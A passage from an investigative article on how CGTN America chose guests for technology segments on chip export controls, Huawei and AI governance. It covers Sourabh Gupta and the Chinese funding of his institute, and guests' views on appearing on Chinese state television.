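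The table also includes no one from a Chinese university or research institute. Such guests are common on CGTN's main service. CGTN reported that the service's September 2025 discussion of AI governance included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a member of the United Nations' AI advisory body, and Edgar Perez, a former Citibank vice president. For a February 2025 panel on DeepSeek, CGTN's *Shaking the tech world* (2025) lists fellows of two Chinese think tanks, the Taihe Institute and the Center for China and Globalization. It also describes Angela Li's post more fully, noting that the China Development Forum she chaired belongs to the students' union of the London School of Economics.

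### Sourabh Gupta and his institute

Gupta appears in four of the eleven rows in the table. He has also been a regular guest on The Heat, but none of his known appearances there was about technology.

He is well qualified to discuss it. He heads the Trade and Technology programme at ICAS and has worked in Washington research and political risk for two decades, according to his biography at East Asia Forum, a website on Asian policy. But The Heat mostly invited him to talk about other things. The institute's media pages contain 21 entries for him on the show, posted from April 2019, on China's relations with Europe, to February 2026, on the overturning of Trump's tariffs. Two entries from 5 August 2025 may refer to the same programme.

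Eight of the 21 entries concern tariffs or trade talks, and seven of those date from June to November 2025, when ICAS and its staff were following the negotiations closely. Six more concern meetings or membership of international groups such as the G20 and BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies that includes China. The others range from China's economy to an Indian election. The titles may not show every topic discussed. In May 2022, for example, ICAS noted that Gupta discussed President Biden's trip to East Asia, which Biden had begun at a Samsung chip factory in South Korea.

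ICAS lists four technology interviews that Gupta gave to Global Business and World Today. The first, listed in May 2023, was about US-China competition in semiconductors and the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States and restricts recipients from expanding advanced production in China. It is the only known CGTN America programme whose listed subject is chips. The other three, from December 2024 and January 2025, covered the legal fight over TikTok. The listings don't include his arguments.

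His institute, ICAS, gets most of its money from China. ICAS describes itself as independent on its FAQ page and names the Hainan Freeport Research Foundation as its main funder. That foundation is affiliated with the National Institute for South China Sea Studies, a state-backed Chinese think tank, according to Lingua Sinica's *Hainan Nanhai Research Foundation*, which uses the foundation's other name. The head of ICAS, Nong Hong, also holds a research post at that think tank, according to her University of Alberta biography, *Nong Hong*.

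Hong called ICAS "a Chinese think tank based in the heart of downtown Washington" in its *2019 Annual Report* (2020). In a 2017 article that Lingua Sinica quotes, Elizabeth Economy, an American specialist on China, wrote that ICAS was "not a think tank but a channel for propaganda" and that its commentary lacked any critical analysis of China.

Some of the institute's publications are close to Beijing's position. In 2024 ICAS published a commentary by Ao Gu titled "Excluding China from the global AI development is a wrong game to play", and another in which Gu called for US-China talks on AI that were not focused on security. In January 2025 Gupta gave an interview to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. ICAS gave the interview a title about how unilateral economic rules would ultimately harm the United States, an argument Chinese ministries often make.

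None of this proves that the funder tells Gupta what to say, and broadcasters with no connection to Beijing have also sought his views. National Public Radio interviewed him about the CHIPS Act in August 2022, and Voice of America, which the US government funds, quoted him on China's technology in 2019. A Washington talk show that airs most days also has an ordinary reason to keep inviting him, because it needs guests who know the subject, live nearby and accept invitations.

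The funding still matters to viewers because the institute's name does not show who pays for it. If Gupta is introduced only as a Washington analyst, viewers may assume he is independent, even though his employer depends on Chinese money. It is not known whether CGTN America told viewers about the funding.

### Susan Aaronson on AI governance

Aaronson's case is simpler, since she works for an American university and directs its Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub. GW TAI published a still from her interview with Mike Walter and a link to the YouTube recording, but apparently no transcript. Its short summary gives her subject but not her conclusions. The interview is therefore evidence that CGTN America asked an American academic about AI governance, but not that she supported or criticised either government's approach.

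### Were supporters of chip controls among the guests?

Many people in Washington could have made the case for chip controls, including Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden. In *China stands to close gap in tech race with relaxed US controls* (2026), an article by the law firm Covington, he rejected the industry's claim that it needs Chinese customers to pay for innovation. He said companies could sell their chips in many other countries, and that selling American technology to China would only give it a foundation for its own. He also said Chinese chipmakers were a couple of generations behind because the controls on chipmaking tools had made it harder for them to produce advanced chips at scale.

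Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, argued in The Hill against relaxing the controls. McFaul also spoke to BBC News when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, according to CSET's *Trump gives Nvidia green light to sell advanced AI chips to China* (2025).

Neither Estevez nor the CSET analysts appear among CGTN America's known guests, and it is unclear whether the channel ever invited them. CGTN's main service, however, has interviewed Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the controls. *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang* (2025) introduced a conversation in China about the return of Nvidia's H20 chip to the Chinese market and why Chinese competition was "something to embrace, not fear".

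### How the choice of guests can carry a view

Even when a host asks fair questions, viewers can get a one-sided picture if all the guests start from the same assumption. The guests may disagree about whether a policy will work, or what a president should concede in negotiations, but viewers miss the main argument if nobody defends the policy's purpose.

The July 2019 edition of The Heat on Huawei is a possible example. Tangen said the United States would not believe Huawei's promise that its equipment contained no back doors (hidden ways in for spies), because people assume others are willing to do what they would do themselves. He thought the real problem was that the United States had fallen two years behind. According to CGTN, Bey said the president might weaken his political position by making a deal he could not sell to Congress and the public.

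Both points can be true whether or not Huawei was a security risk. The half-hour may also have included someone who thought it was. But Tangen was the channel's commentator, and the only named guest on the Huawei podcast a month earlier was one of the channel's correspondents.

By contrast, a debate on the same subject held a few days earlier by another Washington organisation, CSIS's *Debate* (28 June 2019), had two speakers for severe restrictions on Huawei's business and two against. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security and Erin Ennis of the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, were on opposite sides. A talk show need not follow the rules of a formal debate, but the event shows that producers could have found informed people in Washington to defend the restrictions.

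CGTN America has also presented a guest's opinion as fact. When the basketball player David West appeared in August 2020, the channel wrote that he would talk about "the western media's skewed coverage of Hong Kong", although whether the coverage was skewed was disputed.

The table is far too incomplete to establish that CGTN America chose guests in order to exclude supporters of chip controls. It has only five names from The Heat over seven years. In 2019 the show aired every weekday, according to CGTN, which is about 260 editions a year, and most of them had more than one guest if the show kept to its usual format.

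The surviving names are also an unrepresentative sample. Gupta features so heavily mainly because ICAS diligently publicises its staff's interviews. A guest who regretted appearing would have little reason to publicise it. Supporters of the controls may have declined invitations, particularly after the channel registered as a foreign agent, and declined invitations usually leave no public record.

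MediaLinks TV says it sometimes asks US officials and representatives of American businesses, civic groups and universities to comment on the news "to promote balanced and neutral coverage". It used the same wording in its previous half-yearly statement. The company is describing its own intentions, so the statement is not independent evidence of whom it invited. The recordings at the Justice Department would show who appeared, but checking the claim properly would also require knowing who refused.

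### Whether to accept an invitation

Guests disagree about appearing on Chinese state television. For *How the CCP’s propaganda machine uses Western elites to bolster its legitimacy*, the Washington Examiner asked people who had appeared on CGTN about the issue and printed answers on both sides. The Examiner was openly hostile to the network, and none of the guests it quoted was talking about chips.

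Some guests said they had not known who controlled the network. Charles Kuck, an immigration lawyer who teaches at Emory University, said he "would not have appeared" had he known that the State Department had designated CGTN a foreign mission. The Canadian music critic Alan Cross said he would turn down future requests. Ken Kuttner, an economist at Williams College, said his segment on American inflation "didn't have an obvious political agenda", but learning of the network's link to the Communist Party's propaganda department made him hesitant to return.

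Others saw no reason to refuse. Roger Smith, an emeritus professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania, was critical of China and knew that the party controlled CGTN. He answered journalists by "conveying the truth as I understand it", whatever their employers' politics. He said CGTN had presented his statements accurately and tried to include both sides. John Tamny, an editor at RealClear Markets, had not known about the government's role but said he would keep appearing, because he supported free trade with China and thought the coverage fair.

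Gene Rossi, a former federal prosecutor, said CGTN "imposed no limitations whatsoever" on his comments. He saw his appearance as a chance to praise the United States on Chinese television. He had checked who else had been on the network and was reassured to find Tony Blair, Henry Kissinger and Hillary Clinton.

Rossi's reasoning also helps explain why some people object to guests appearing on CGTN. Michael Lucci, who runs the national security group State Armor, told the Washington Examiner that Beijing uses American voices to make its propaganda more believable. On this view, a guest can speak freely and be represented accurately but still lend the network credibility, which then attracts other guests. Smith and Rossi addressed a different concern, that CGTN might censor or distort what they said. Their experience is good evidence against that, at least for their own interviews, though the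 Justice Department cited an earlier case in which the Washington channel cut sensitive remarks.

A supporter of chip controls who refuses an invitation avoids lending the channel credibility, but also makes a one-sided panel more likely and gives producers an honest excuse for it.

The editor of NASAWatch, a website about NASA, gave the clearest statement about payment. When a reader pointed out that CGTN America was a registered foreign agent, the editor replied that he was not paid to appear and that "they have NEVER edited my comments". He added that he had also been on Voice of America, Deutsche Welle, the BBC and Canada's CBC, all of which are government-owned or government-funded.

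MediaLinks TV does not list guest fees separately in its recent statements, though broad headings such as "legal, accounting and consulting" could include any it paid. A regular commentator such as Tangen may have had different terms from a one-time guest.
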